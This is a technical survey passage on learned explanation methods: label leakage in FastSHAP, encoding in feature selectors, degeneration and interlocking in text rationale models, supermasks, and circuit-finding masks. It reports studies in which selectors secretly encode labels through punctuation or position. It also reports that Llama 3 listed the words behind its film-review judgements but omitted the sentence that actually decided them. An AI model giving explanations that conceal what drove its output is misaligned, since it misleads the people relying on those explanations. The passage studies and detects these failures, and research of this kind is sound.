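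These experiments do not settle whether the predictor should be trained first. The joint method did better on the digit panels, but it also filled gaps better, and Senetaire and colleagues did not compare the two schedules using the same multiple imputation. There is still a theoretical reason to train the predictor separately. Under joint training, a selector can still keep a meaningless coin flip only when it happens to match the label, and the predictor can learn to rely on it. A predictor trained without the selector would gain nothing by using the coin flip. Training the predictor separately and filling the gaps with plausible values would therefore block both this code and the drawn digits, at least if the generated values are good enough.

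### Explanations that favour one class

FastSHAP gives separate scores for each class, so its user has to decide which class to explain. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that this decision can leak the label. Features get high scores if they support the chosen class and low scores if they count against it, so an explanation that shows only the top features makes the class look more likely than it is.

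Their example is a model that predicts from a discharge summary whether a patient will return to hospital. The full text might give a probability of 55%. If the explanation leaves out "denies" from a note that the patient denies chest pain, the probability could appear to be 80%.

When the user chooses the true label, the selected features can predict it better than the complete input. The explanation then contains information that the model never had. Choosing the model's predicted class prevents this on average, because that class depends only on the input, but the explanation can still exaggerate the model's confidence on particular inputs. Separate training does not affect either problem, and both can arise even with a perfect surrogate and exact Shapley values.

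The proposed remedy, FastSHAP-KL, changes what the explainer has to predict. It values a subset by how close the surrogate's prediction from that subset comes to its prediction from the full input, across all classes at once:

$$v(S) \;=\; -\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x_S)\big)$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A feature now scores well if it brings the prediction closer to the full prediction, whichever class the feature supports.

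Jethani and colleagues tested this on heart recordings, retinal images and discharge summaries. When explaining the true label, many class-specific methods appeared to predict it better from a few features than from all of them. FastSHAP-KL mostly did not, though it slightly exceeded the full-input score on the retinal images. Exceeding that score is impossible in theory, so the excess gives an idea of the surrogate's error. The class-specific methods had a larger excess, which suggests that most of it was leakage.

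The results were mixed with the predicted class. The researchers scored each method by the log-probability of the correct label, averaged over explanations of every size, so values closer to zero are better. FastSHAP-KL did better than FastSHAP on the retinal images (−1.400 against −1.851) and the heart recordings (−0.075 against −0.088), but slightly worse on the discharge summaries (−0.634 against −0.627).

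### A formal definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn the idea of encoding into a condition that a researcher can test. Let v now stand for a set of selected features and a for their values. Let E be 1 if the explanation selects exactly that set and 0 otherwise. The explanation encodes if, for some explanations that occur with positive probability,

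$$p(y \mid x_v = a,\; E = 1)\;\neq\; p(y\mid x_v = a)$$

The right-hand side is what can be inferred about the label from the values alone. The left-hand side also uses the fact that the explainer chose to show those values. The two can differ only if the visible values leave some doubt about which features the explainer would select, and the selection carries further information about the label. An explainer that picks features by tossing a coin meets the first requirement but not the second, so it does not encode.

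This standard is looser than the one Oosterhuis and colleagues use, which also forbids the selection from revealing hidden features. In the earlier two-coin example, a selector that looks at both coins and shows a 0 whenever either coin is 0 may reveal that the other coin is 1. Puli and colleagues' definition permits this because the visible 0 already determines the label.

The paper's example uses three fair coins, a, b and c. If c is 1, the label copies a with probability 0.9 and is the opposite of a otherwise. If c is 0, it depends on b in the same way. One possible explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c.

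Knowing only that a is 1 makes label 1 70% likely, because the probability is 90% in the half of cases where c is 1 and 50% in the other half, where a is irrelevant. But the explanation shows a only when c is 1, so anyone who knows this can infer c from the selection of a and raise the estimate by 20 percentage points, to 90%.

The table compares this explanation with three that do not encode. We assume that EVAL-X, the evaluator trained on random masks, is perfect. Its score is the average log-probability of the label given the visible values. The last column is for a correction described below.

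| What the explanation shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and the coin that c points to | no | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| only the coin that c points to | yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| always a | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| always c | no | −0.69 | −0.69 |

### Which scores detect encoding

Puli and colleagues distinguish two levels of detection. A *weak detector* never gives its best possible score to an explanation that encodes. A *strong detector* ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does.

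EVAL-X is provably a weak detector but not a strong one, as the table illustrates. It gives its highest score to the explanation that includes c. But if explanations may show only one coin, that explanation is ruled out and the encoding explanation scores highest. Size limits are normal in practice because people want short explanations.

This affects REAL-X, which trains its selector on the same kind of score. Puli and colleagues let REAL-X select only one feature on simulated data with the same structure, and at least 80% of its selections matched the encoding explanation. They repeated the test on images made of four patches, where the colour of one patch determines which of two animal pictures sets the label. REAL-X selected the animal picture and left out the colour on every image. It had always found the switch feature in the 2021 experiments, but it could select several features in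 those. When the selector can pick very few features, the random masks do not stop it from leaving out the one that guided its choice.

ROAR and FRESH fail even as weak detectors. As Puli and colleagues formalise them, both methods remove the selected features and check how well the rest predict the label. A good explanation should leave nothing useful behind. In the three-coin case, removing the coin that c points to leaves c and an irrelevant coin, which together don't help predict the label, so the encoding explanation gets a perfect score.

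STRIPE-X, their own detector, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} \;=\; \text{EVAL-X} \;-\; \alpha\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,I(E;\,y\mid x_v=a)\,\big]$$

The term I is the mutual information between the selection and the label once the values are known. It is zero for an explanation that does not encode. In the three-coin case it is about 0.10 for the encoding explanation, so the score falls from −0.44 to −2.48 with α = 20, the value Puli and colleagues use. Guessing from the label's overall frequency scores −0.69 for two equally common labels. An explanation that does not encode cannot score below such guessing, so a lower score is a warning sign of encoding.

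On the patch images, EVAL-X scored the encoding explanation higher (−0.41) than one that always shows the same animal patch (−0.61). STRIPE-X reversed the order, scoring them −0.87 and −0.61. STRIPE-X still relies on trained networks to estimate both terms, and a large α magnifies any error in the penalty. The proof guarantees a sufficient α for each pair of explanations, but not a single value that works for all pairs.

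Any explainer that reads the whole input but shows only part of it can encode, even if it was not trained as a selector. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, to judge short film reviews and list all the words behind each judgement. Every review applied one adjective to the writer's day and another to the film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. On more than 70% of the data, Llama 3 listed the adjective that described the film but omitted the closing sentence that determined which adjective that was. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78. Nobody had trained a predictor alongside these explanations, so joint training cannot have caused the encoding.

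### Ordinary prediction errors

An explainer with a sound objective can still predict badly. For example, *GRAIL* (2026) trains a convolutional network, which treats every position alike, to reproduce a slow method's scores for time series. Without an extra input that indicates the position, the network learned only the average score. This failure is easy to notice because the researcher can compare the network's output with the correct scores.

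Errors on individual inputs are harder to spot, because checking each one would mean running the slow method again. Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer two ways to predict them. The first trains the explainer 20 times from different random starting points and measures how much the scores vary on an input. The second trains another network to predict the explainer's error directly. The user can then accept the explanations with a low predicted error and use more computation on the rest.

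They tested this on two tabular tasks and two text classifiers, with the mean squared difference from a slow, high-quality explanation as the error:

| Task | Average error, all inputs | Error bound for the half rated most reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Income from census data | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Popularity of news articles | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxicity of short texts | 0.032 | 0.007 |

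The filter removes more than three quarters of the error on the census and toxicity tasks but works much less well on news articles. Repeated training can't detect a mistake that all 20 explainers make, because their scores agree and the predicted error is low. The error-predicting network avoids this problem, but it learns from approximate explanations because exact ones take too much computation.

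For inputs that fail the filter, Monteiro Paes and colleagues take a weighted average of the explainer's scores and a fresh estimate from a sampling method, with weights fitted separately for each level of predicted error. This average was more accurate than the fresh estimate alone, even where the explainer was less accurate than the fresh estimate. In one Yelp review that the classifier judged negative, the explainer missed the words "not amazing" and highlighted "Better than". The combined explanation corrected this and reduced the error from 0.31 to 0.07.

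None of these checks would detect encoding or label leakage. They measure distance to a reference explanation, so an explainer that perfectly reproduces a misleading reference would pass.

### Language models

The text results above come from classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa, fairly small language models that assign a label to a text. The explainer for such a classifier is usually trained completely separately. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes one version of this, in which a sampling method first computes Shapley estimates for a set of texts and a BERT-based explainer then learns to reproduce them. An average error of 0.11 on Yelp reviews, and mistakes like the one about the pizza crust's "not amazing" cheese, suggest that such explanations are useful for screening many texts but that each one needs checking before anyone relies on it.

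Recent work also scores a language model's components instead of its input words. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns scores for attention heads and feed-forward layers. These scores average about 2.0 on a measure of how well the top-ranked components preserve the model's performance, while gradient methods and earlier learned masks reach at most about 1.3. The result is a substantial improvement in ranking components, but it does not test how accurately a single pass of an explainer can replace a slow computation.

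The slow computation is less dependable for models that write text. The mathematical guarantees of Shapley values assume that the same input always produces the same output, but language models usually generate text partly at random. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that whether the guarantees hold depends on the implementation, and that faster variants match the exact values less closely. An explainer trained on many such scores could average out the random noise, but it would reproduce any systematic error.

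## Degenerate solutions in text rationale models

In text classification, the selector and predictor often make up the whole model. The selector picks a few words, called the *rationale*, and the predictor classifies the text from those words alone, so every prediction comes with an explanation. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced this design two years before L2X.

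### One loss for both networks

Lei and colleagues wanted rationales that are short, read as phrases and are enough to make the prediction. Their selector, which they call a generator, reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of selection. A random draw from these probabilities produces a mask z of zeros and ones. The predictor reads the selected words and outputs a rating ŷ. Both networks learn to reduce the same cost, averaged over draws:

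$$\lVert \hat y - y\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_t z_t \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_t \lvert z_t - z_{t-1}\rvert$$

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the predicted rating. The second penalizes every selected word, and the third penalizes every switch between dropped and selected words. Five consecutive words in the middle of a text produce two switches, while five isolated words produce ten.

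The networks train without labels showing which words are correct. Lei and colleagues trained them on beer reviews averaging 145 words, with separate star ratings for appearance, smell and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). In about 1,000 other reviews, annotators had marked which sentences discuss which aspect. The selected words fell in sentences marked for the matching aspect 96% of the time for appearance, 95% for smell and 80% for palate. For an attention model, the figures were 81%, 88% and 65%.

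A word the selector drops cannot affect the predictor. Later papers call this guarantee "certification of exclusion" and treat it as the main advantage over attention weights. But the selector takes every word as input, and the guarantee does not cover how it chooses which words to keep.

### Degeneration

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, describe a failure they call *degeneration*, in which the rationale signals the class through trivial features such as position or punctuation. In their simplest example, the selector shows the first word of a text for one class and the last word for the other, much like the position codes of feature selectors. The selector might also signal the class through its choice of token, picking a full stop from positive beer reviews and a comma from negative ones. Most reviews contain both marks, so neither indicates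 whether the reviewer liked the beer, but the predictor can infer the class from whichever one it receives.

Yu and colleagues measured the effect while trying to raise accuracy. When limited to 10% of the words, the 2016 design classified 82.1% of beer reviews correctly by appearance, compared with 87.6% for a classifier that read the full text. Yu and colleagues then gave the selector an extra input, the label that a classifier predicts from the full text. Accuracy rose to 87.1%, but the share of selected words that matched the human annotations fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. For one beer that looked "like swamp water", the rationale was a full stop, the word "looks" and two instances of "no".

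Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *FR*. They first trained the selector to include a review's first word if the review was positive and leave it out if it was negative. Once the selector did this correctly 75.5% of the time, they trained it and the predictor together as usual. They scored rationales by F1 against the words that annotators had marked. On the palate aspect, F1 was 8.8, compared with 65.5 in an ordinary run, but accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 90.0%, so accuracy alone would have given little sign of the problem.

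### Interlocking

A selector and predictor can also get stuck without developing a code between them. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this *interlocking*. Early in training, the selector may settle on a poor passage by chance. The predictor fits that passage and never learns to use a better one. If the selector then switches to the better passage, the predictor performs poorly and the loss rises, so training pushes the selector back to the poor one.

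Their example has two sentences, of which sentence 1 is more informative. Both networks share the loss in each cell:

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector shows sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector shows sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

Suppose training has reached the lower right cell, with a loss of 2. If only the selector changes, the loss rises to 10. If only the predictor changes, it rises to 20. Both would have to change at once to reach the loss of 1, so the worse solution is stable.

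Mixing the two sentences doesn't help. If the selector shows sentence 1 with probability p, the average loss is 20 − 19p for a predictor fitted to sentence 1 and 2 + 8p for one fitted to sentence 2. With the better of the two predictors at each p, the loss climbs from 2 at p = 0 to about 7.3 at p = 2/3, then falls to 1 at p = 1. A selector that starts below 2/3 therefore moves towards sentence 2. Yu and colleagues prove that the loss under the best available predictor is concave in the selection probabilities, so it can have low points at several extremes.

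The trap requires a predictor that does badly on passages it rarely sees, which is realistic for a network partway through training. Concavity alone isn't enough, because a straight line is also concave, and a predictor that could learn both sentences equally well would produce a straight line sloping down towards sentence 1.

To induce interlocking, Yu and colleagues trained the predictor for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on only the first sentence of each review, which is usually about appearance. They then trained both networks to predict aroma or palate. The selector still chose the first sentence in 80.5% of aroma reviews and in every palate review, though that sentence contains the right passage in at most 0.5% of reviews. F1 was 11.0 for aroma and 0.6 for palate, compared with 65.9 and 51.0 in normal training.

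Accuracy also fell, from about 84% to 77% for aroma and 76% for palate. Interlocking can therefore be visible as a drop in accuracy, whereas a good code causes no drop. The drop can be small, however. In another test, the researchers added punctuation to the first sentence, and this punctuation matched the palate label 80% of the time. F1 was again 0.6, but accuracy was still 82.0%.

### Four remedies

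**Predicting from the leftover words.** The 2019 paper adds a third network that is trained to predict the label from the words the selector left out. Training penalises the selector unless this network does worse than the main predictor by a set margin. If the selector picks only a full stop, the third network can use all the informative words to predict the label. For the selector that received the predicted label, this method brought the match with human annotations back up from 68.4% to 85.7%, while accuracy fell by about one point.

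The third network encourages the selector to include informative words in the rationale, but it doesn't stop the selector from including codes. A selector with room for ten words can include nine informative ones and a full stop, and the predictor may still rely on the full stop. The benefit was also hard to reproduce. In the 2021 comparison by Yu and colleagues, F1 was higher with the third network only on aroma (66.7, against 65.9 without it). It was lower on appearance (68.2 against 72.8) and palate (50.3 against 51.0).

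**Soft attention during training.** The 2021 paper adds a second predictor that reads every word, weighted by the selector's scores. Low-scoring words still have some influence, so this predictor can learn from passages that the selector would otherwise hide. The selector learns only through this second predictor and a penalty for disagreement between the two predictors. After training, only the predictor that reads the selected words is used.

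F1 rose to 70.0 on aroma and 58.0 on palate. In the test with 20 epochs of misleading training, F1 was 46.3 on aroma instead of 11.0, but it stayed at 0.6 on palate. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) objects that the method is not guaranteed to escape interlocking and requires tuning an extra parameter. The results are for selecting whole sentences. Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023) note in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* that selecting single words is harder because the selector can then choose words like "a" or "the".

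Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that the predictor learns faster than the selector, so it adapts to poor early selections. The ordinary design worked best when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's. In their method, FR, the two networks share an encoder, which turns words into internal representations, but have separate final layers. They prove that at the optimum the predictor gives the same output for all rationales made only of uninformative words, which would prevent the selector from using punctuation to encode the label.

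The proof assumes a model that fits the data perfectly. In practice, FR reached an F1 of 51.0 in the first-word test, compared with 8.8 for the ordinary design. FR still makes mistakes, such as rating cleanliness as positive in one hotel review because of words about breakfast and friendly staff.

**Agreement with a predictor trained on full text.** A predictor that understands a few well-chosen words should also be able to classify the whole review. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that it often cannot. Given full hotel reviews, the predictor in the ordinary design recognised only 1% of those with a positive service rating and none of those with a positive cleanliness rating, though it classified the rationales well.

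A method called DAR trains a second predictor on full texts and freezes it. The selector must then choose words from which both this predictor and its usual one can predict the label. The difference between DAR and the ordinary design was largest when the selector and its usual predictor were both built on BERT, probably because a stronger model can pick up subtler codes. On beer appearance, the ordinary design had an accuracy of 92.1% and an F1 of 20.5, while DAR had an accuracy of 89.9% and an F1 of 72.8.

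However, the frozen predictor has never trained on short extracts, so the selector can exploit its errors on them, as with other fixed graders.

The table gives F1 scores for word-level selection, as reported in the papers on FR and DAR. It includes an earlier method from *Distribution Matching for Rationalization* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which trains the rationale to resemble the full text in internal representation and in prediction.

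| Method | Beer appearance | Beer aroma | Beer palate | Hotel service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary design | 72.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 | 33.5 |
| Distribution matching | 70.7 | 59.3 | 52.0 | 43.3 |
| Soft attention | 72.5 | 63.2 | 57.4 | 37.2 |
| Shared encoder (FR) | 82.8 | 73.4 | 67.0 | 44.8 |
| Full-text predictor (DAR) | 79.8 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 48.4 |

FR and DAR are clearly ahead on most of these tasks, but the baseline's score depends heavily on the setup. The ordinary design scores 65.5 on palate here and 51.0 in the 2021 paper, a larger gap than most of the improvements. Soft attention scores higher than the ordinary design in that paper but lower here.

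### Correlations that the selector adds to clean data

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the selector can create misleading correlations even when the dataset has none. Researchers often blame misleading rationales on correlations already in the data. For example, if hotels with good service also tend to be clean, a model can predict one from comments about the other.

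Suppose every review contains a full stop and a comma, and the two classes are equally common. Neither mark is related to the label. An untrained selector might happen to pick the full stop from 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones, and the comma from the rest. Among the examples that reach the predictor, a full stop now means a positive review 60% of the time. The predictor learns this, which rewards the selector for picking the full stop from positive reviews even more often. In the paper's terms, a pattern T can be independent of the label Y in the data and still depend on it once a selector g has done the sampling:

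$$P(Y\mid T) = P(Y), \qquad P(Y\mid T, g)\neq P(Y)$$

This is close to Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding, but here the correlation can begin by accident, before the selector has learned anything about the label.

Liu and colleagues trained a selector to keep about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these arbitrary extracts reached about 95% training accuracy for aroma. Another predictor, trained on full reviews, reached only about 58% on the same extracts, so the extracts seem to contain little real evidence.

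The first predictor may instead have memorised many of the roughly 30,000 training texts, since it did much worse on new reviews. The 58% may also be too low, because the second predictor had not been trained on such fragments. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a predictor can reward a useless selection than that the two networks had developed a code.

Their remedy, A2I, adds a second selector, called the attacker, that looks for words in the same review that make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can easily find one in a negative review. The predictor then has to learn to output 50% for whatever the attacker picks. Real praise is harder for the attacker to use, since a negative review often contains none.

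This makes a code costly but doesn't make it impossible. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews in which the selector shows a given phrase, and P₂ the share of negative reviews in which the attacker finds it. Liu and colleagues' analysis implies that the predictor settles on this probability of a positive review:

$$\frac{P_1 + P_2/2}{P_1 + P_2}$$

The paper shows that real evidence survives the attack, since a phrase no more common in negative reviews than in positive ones gets a probability of at least 75%. But a full stop that appears in every review also gets exactly 75%, so the code could still work. A phrase found in every positive review and a tenth of negative ones gets about 95%, so the selector has an incentive to prefer such a phrase when the review contains one.

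In practice, the remedy seems to work better than this worst case. The attacker usually flipped the prediction of the ordinary design, but with A2I it succeeded only about half the time, no better than chance. With 10% of words selected, adding A2I raised F1 on beer appearance from 48.8 to 57.8 for the ordinary design and from 50.8 to 57.7 for FR. Gains on aroma and palate were about three points. All the text results come from a single random seed, so some of the smaller gains could be noise.

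### What readers infer from a rationale

F1 measures agreement with human annotators. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that such agreement is the wrong goal for an explanation. A person disputing a decision needs to know how the model reached it, and a convincing rationale for a wrong decision makes the error harder to find.

Researchers usually call a rationale faithful if the predictor saw nothing else, but readers tend to infer more from the term. For instance, *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the 2016 design as ensuring that the selected words "were responsible for the classification".

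Jacovi and Goldberg describe two natural ways to read highlighted words: as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything that informed it, or as evidence, chosen afterwards to support it. The design guarantees neither. Because it officially selects words before predicting, they are not evidence for an earlier decision. But the selector may have computed the answer before choosing the words, in which case they are not a neutral summary either.

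To test for hidden signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a new classifier to predict a model's decision from the mask alone, without the words. With masks from the 2016 design, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41.4% on news topics, where chance is 25%. With masks from a version of FRESH that trains the selector and predictor separately, it was right 54.2% and 35.4% of the time, so separate training reduced the signal but did not remove it.

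As the paper acknowledges, this does not prove that the predictor uses the signal. A mask that selects real evidence can also reveal the label, for example if reviewers put their complaints at the end. The test is most useful for comparing methods on the same data.

A selector can mislead readers even when the predictor uses the highlighted words in the ordinary way. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but says the writer was disappointed that it was so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it highlights only "disappointed", which leads the predictor to output "negative". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the result, but the explanation does not show this, and a reader would think the model had only misinterpreted one word. Human annotators might well approve the highlight, so a high F1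 score would not expose the problem.

In an alternative design, the predictor first decides from the full text. A selector then looks for words that lead the same predictor to the same decision, and the system checks that they do. The selector therefore cannot influence the answer, and the highlighted words are openly presented as supporting evidence. Using the full text also avoids the accuracy lost when the predictor sees only part of it. However, many different sets of words may pass the check, including some that had little to do with the original decision.

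## Learned masks over weights and activations

A selector that picks words or pixels can encode the answer only if a predictor learns to decode its selections. A mask over a network's weights doesn't require this, because choosing which weights to keep can produce a good classifier even when the weights are random.

### Supermasks

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) showed that a mask alone can lift an untrained network above chance. They froze the network's random weights, multiplied each by 0 or 1, and called a mask that achieved this a *supermask*. One simple way to find a supermask is to train the network, mark the weights that ended up large and kept their sign, reset all the weights to their initial random values, and delete the unmarked ones.

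Zhou and colleagues also learned masks directly. They gave each weight a trainable number, which a sigmoid turned into a probability, and at each training step they kept the weight with that probability. Gradient descent changed the probabilities but not the weights. The best version also scaled up the remaining weights in each layer to make up for the deleted ones.

The table shows test accuracies for networks in which all the weights in a layer have the same size and only their signs are random. Guessing would give 10%.

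| Task and network | Mask from a simple rule | Learned mask | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 86.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Small photographs, 2 convolutional layers | 37.4% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Small photographs, 4 convolutional layers | 39.7% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Small photographs, 6 convolutional layers | 41.0% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

A supermask makes a classifier by selecting which of a network's random weights to keep. The same mask applies to every image, so it cannot signal the label of a particular image as L2X does. But the digit network's mask can hold about 266,000 bits, one per weight, which is more than the roughly 183,000 needed to store the labels of all 55,000 training images.

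Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended the idea to ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their algorithm gives each weight a score and keeps the weights with the highest scores in each layer. After each batch, it updates the score of the weight from neuron u to neuron v:

$$s_{uv} \;\leftarrow\; s_{uv} \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\,Z_u\,w_{uv}$$

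Here L is the loss, I_v is the total input to neuron v, Z_u is the output of neuron u, w is the fixed random weight and α is the learning rate. Without the last factor, this would be the usual gradient step for training the weight itself, so the scores receive nearly the same training signal as the weights would.

A large image network called Wide ResNet-50 reached 73.3% accuracy with 30% of its random weights kept. Ordinary training gives the same accuracy in the smaller ResNet-34, which has slightly more weights than the masked network kept, and 78.1% in the full Wide ResNet-50. On an easier image task, wider networks did better even when Ramanujan and colleagues held the number of kept weights constant, so having more masks to choose from helped in itself.

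Selection can produce a working network without deleting any connections. In *Slot Machines* (2021), training selects each connection's weight from a short list of fixed random values. A digit classifier reached 97.0% accuracy with two values per connection and 98.2% with eight.

### Why a random network contains a good subnetwork

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved that a good mask exists whenever the random network is large enough. Let F be the network to imitate, with d inputs and l layers of n neurons each. Its neurons are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and its weights and inputs must stay within fixed bounds. Let G be a network with 2l layers and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Choose any error ε and any failure probability δ. If G is wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ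 it contains a subnetwork G̃ such that

$$\sup_{x}\;\big|\,\tilde G(x) - F(x)\,\big| \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

The required width grows only polynomially in d, n, l, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The subnetwork keeps as many weights as F has, up to a constant factor.

In the proof, two random neurons approximate each weight of F. Suppose F multiplies an input x by 0.5. A hidden neuron with incoming weight W and outgoing weight u contributes u · max(Wx, 0). If both weights are positive and their product is about 0.5, the neuron contributes about 0.5x when x is positive and nothing when x is negative. A neuron with two negative weights and the same product contributes about 0.5x when x is negative and nothing when x is positive. Keeping these two neurons and deleting the rest gives about 0.5x for every x. Roughly one random neuron in 290 has two positive weights with a product within 0.01 of 0.5, so a layer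 of 2,000 has about a 99.9% chance of containing at least one.

The theorem covers what a mask can express but not how to find it. Malach and colleagues note that, under standard computational hardness assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the best mask in every case. But the same is true of ordinary training, and the supermask experiments show that gradient descent often finds good masks anyway.

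Masks that can only remove whole neurons are much weaker than masks that can remove individual weights. Malach and colleagues show that deleting neurons from a two-layer network is only as powerful as keeping the first layer random and training the second. Such a network cannot efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron. The risk that a mask computes something new therefore depends on whether it can remove individual weights or only whole neurons.

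### Subnetworks and circuits in trained networks

Interpretability researchers apply the same technique to trained networks to find the part responsible for a particular behaviour. They freeze the weights and train a mask to delete as much of the network as possible while preserving that behaviour. As in L2X, they replace the choice between 0 and 1 with a smoother gate that gradient descent can adjust.

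Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, use a gate called *hard concrete*. Each weight has an adjustable number θ, and each training step draws a fresh random number U between 0 and 1:

$$S = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{U}{1-U} + \theta\Big)\right), \qquad Z = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,S - 0.1)\big)$$

The constant β controls how strongly S tends towards 0 or 1. S never reaches either value, so the second formula stretches its range slightly beyond both and cuts off anything outside 0 to 1. The gate Z is then exactly 0 when S is below 1/12 and exactly 1 when S is above 11/12. Between those points it changes smoothly with θ. The sparsity penalty is a constant λ times the average probability that a gate is not 0. Researchers still use this recipe. For example, *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*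 (2025) uses it and rounds each gate to 0 or 1 after training.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) point out in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that fractional gates can rescale the weights and so change what the network computes. They use gates that are exactly 0 or 1 when the network runs and treat them as smooth only when calculating gradients. This prevents rescaling, but binary gates alone do not guarantee that the mask has found something already there, because supermasks are binary too.

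Cao and colleagues checked for this by repeating their search on random networks. They first searched BERT for subnetworks that could perform three language tasks, training a small output layer along with each mask. They then repeated the search with BERT's main layers reset to random values, and again with its word representations reset too. For comparison, they trained a probe, a small extra network, on top of the unmasked BERT. The scores below are on each task's usual scale, out of 100.

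| Task | Method | Trained BERT | Main layers random | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | Probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Grammatical structure | Mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | Probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names of people and places | Mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | Probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that masks are better than probes at finding abilities a model already has and worse at learning new ones. Their results support the first claim on all three tasks, but they clearly support the second only for names, and only when the whole model is random. When only the main layers are random, masks and probes score about the same.

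The random columns are baselines for the first column. For grammatical structure, the trained network adds more than 30 points, which is good evidence that training put the ability there. For parts of speech, it adds only six, because the word representations already reveal most of the answer. Without the baselines, the score of 93.4 would have made training's contribution look much larger. The same control is useful for other interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features.

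These masks removed whole neurons, which left less room for new computation than masking single weights. Cao and colleagues also tried a much coarser mask, with one gate for each of BERT's 72 main weight matrices. The masked model still did well on parts of speech and grammatical structure. The mask holds 72 bits, far too few to build a grammar parser from scratch, so most of the ability must lie in BERT's weights or in the trained output layer.

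Csordás and colleagues tested their masks by inverting them. They trained recurrent networks to add two pairs of numbers, then learned a mask for each pair. With the first pair's mask, the network scored 100% on that pair and 1% on the second. With only the weights that this mask had deleted, it scored 2% on the first pair and 100% on the second. They had not trained the inverted mask, so its success is strong evidence that the network itself had two separate parts.

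Methods for finding circuits put gates on larger units. Edge Pruning, from 2024, gates the connections between a language model's components and replaces the signal on a deleted connection with its value on a contrasting input. Matryoshka attribution, the 2026 ranking method, scores whole attention heads and feed-forward layers. There are fewer of these units than weights, which limits what masking can produce. But a circuit search can still choose among thousands of connections, so a comparison with a random network remains useful.

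### Why DiffMask predicts its masks

The methods above learn one mask for a whole task, while others look for a separate mask for each input. One of these, *erasure*, searches for the smallest set of words that is enough to keep the target model's output unchanged. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, argue that erasure suffers from *hindsight bias*, because a word may be removable once the answer is known even though the model needed it to reach that answer.

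One example is a model that receives a list of digits and decides whether it contains more 8s than 1s. When there are more 8s, a single 8 alone produces the same output, so erasure deletes every other digit. But the model is right more than 99% of the time, and it could not be that accurate without counting both the 8s and the 1s.

Their own method, DiffMask, trains one mask predictor for all inputs. At each layer of the target model, a small classifier reads the hidden states (the model's internal activity) up to that point and votes on whether to keep each word. One vote against a word is enough to delete it. The target model then runs again with a learned filler vector in place of the deleted words. Training solves

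$$\min \sum_{x} \lVert z(x)\rVert_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad D\big(f(x),\, f(\hat x)\big) \le m$$

where z is the mask, x̂ is the masked input and m is the largest change in output that the researcher will accept.

A search on a single input can try masks until one happens to work, but a shared predictor must apply the same rule to every input, using only what the hidden states contain at that depth. At the first layer of the digit model, the states do not yet show which digits matter for the question, so DiffMask keeps all the digits. At the next layer the states do show this, and DiffMask keeps every 8 and every 1.

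De Cao and colleagues designed the digit model so that they knew the correct answer for its hidden states. The average distance from that answer was 0.00 for DiffMask, 0.27 for exact erasure and between 0.18 and 0.27 for three other methods.

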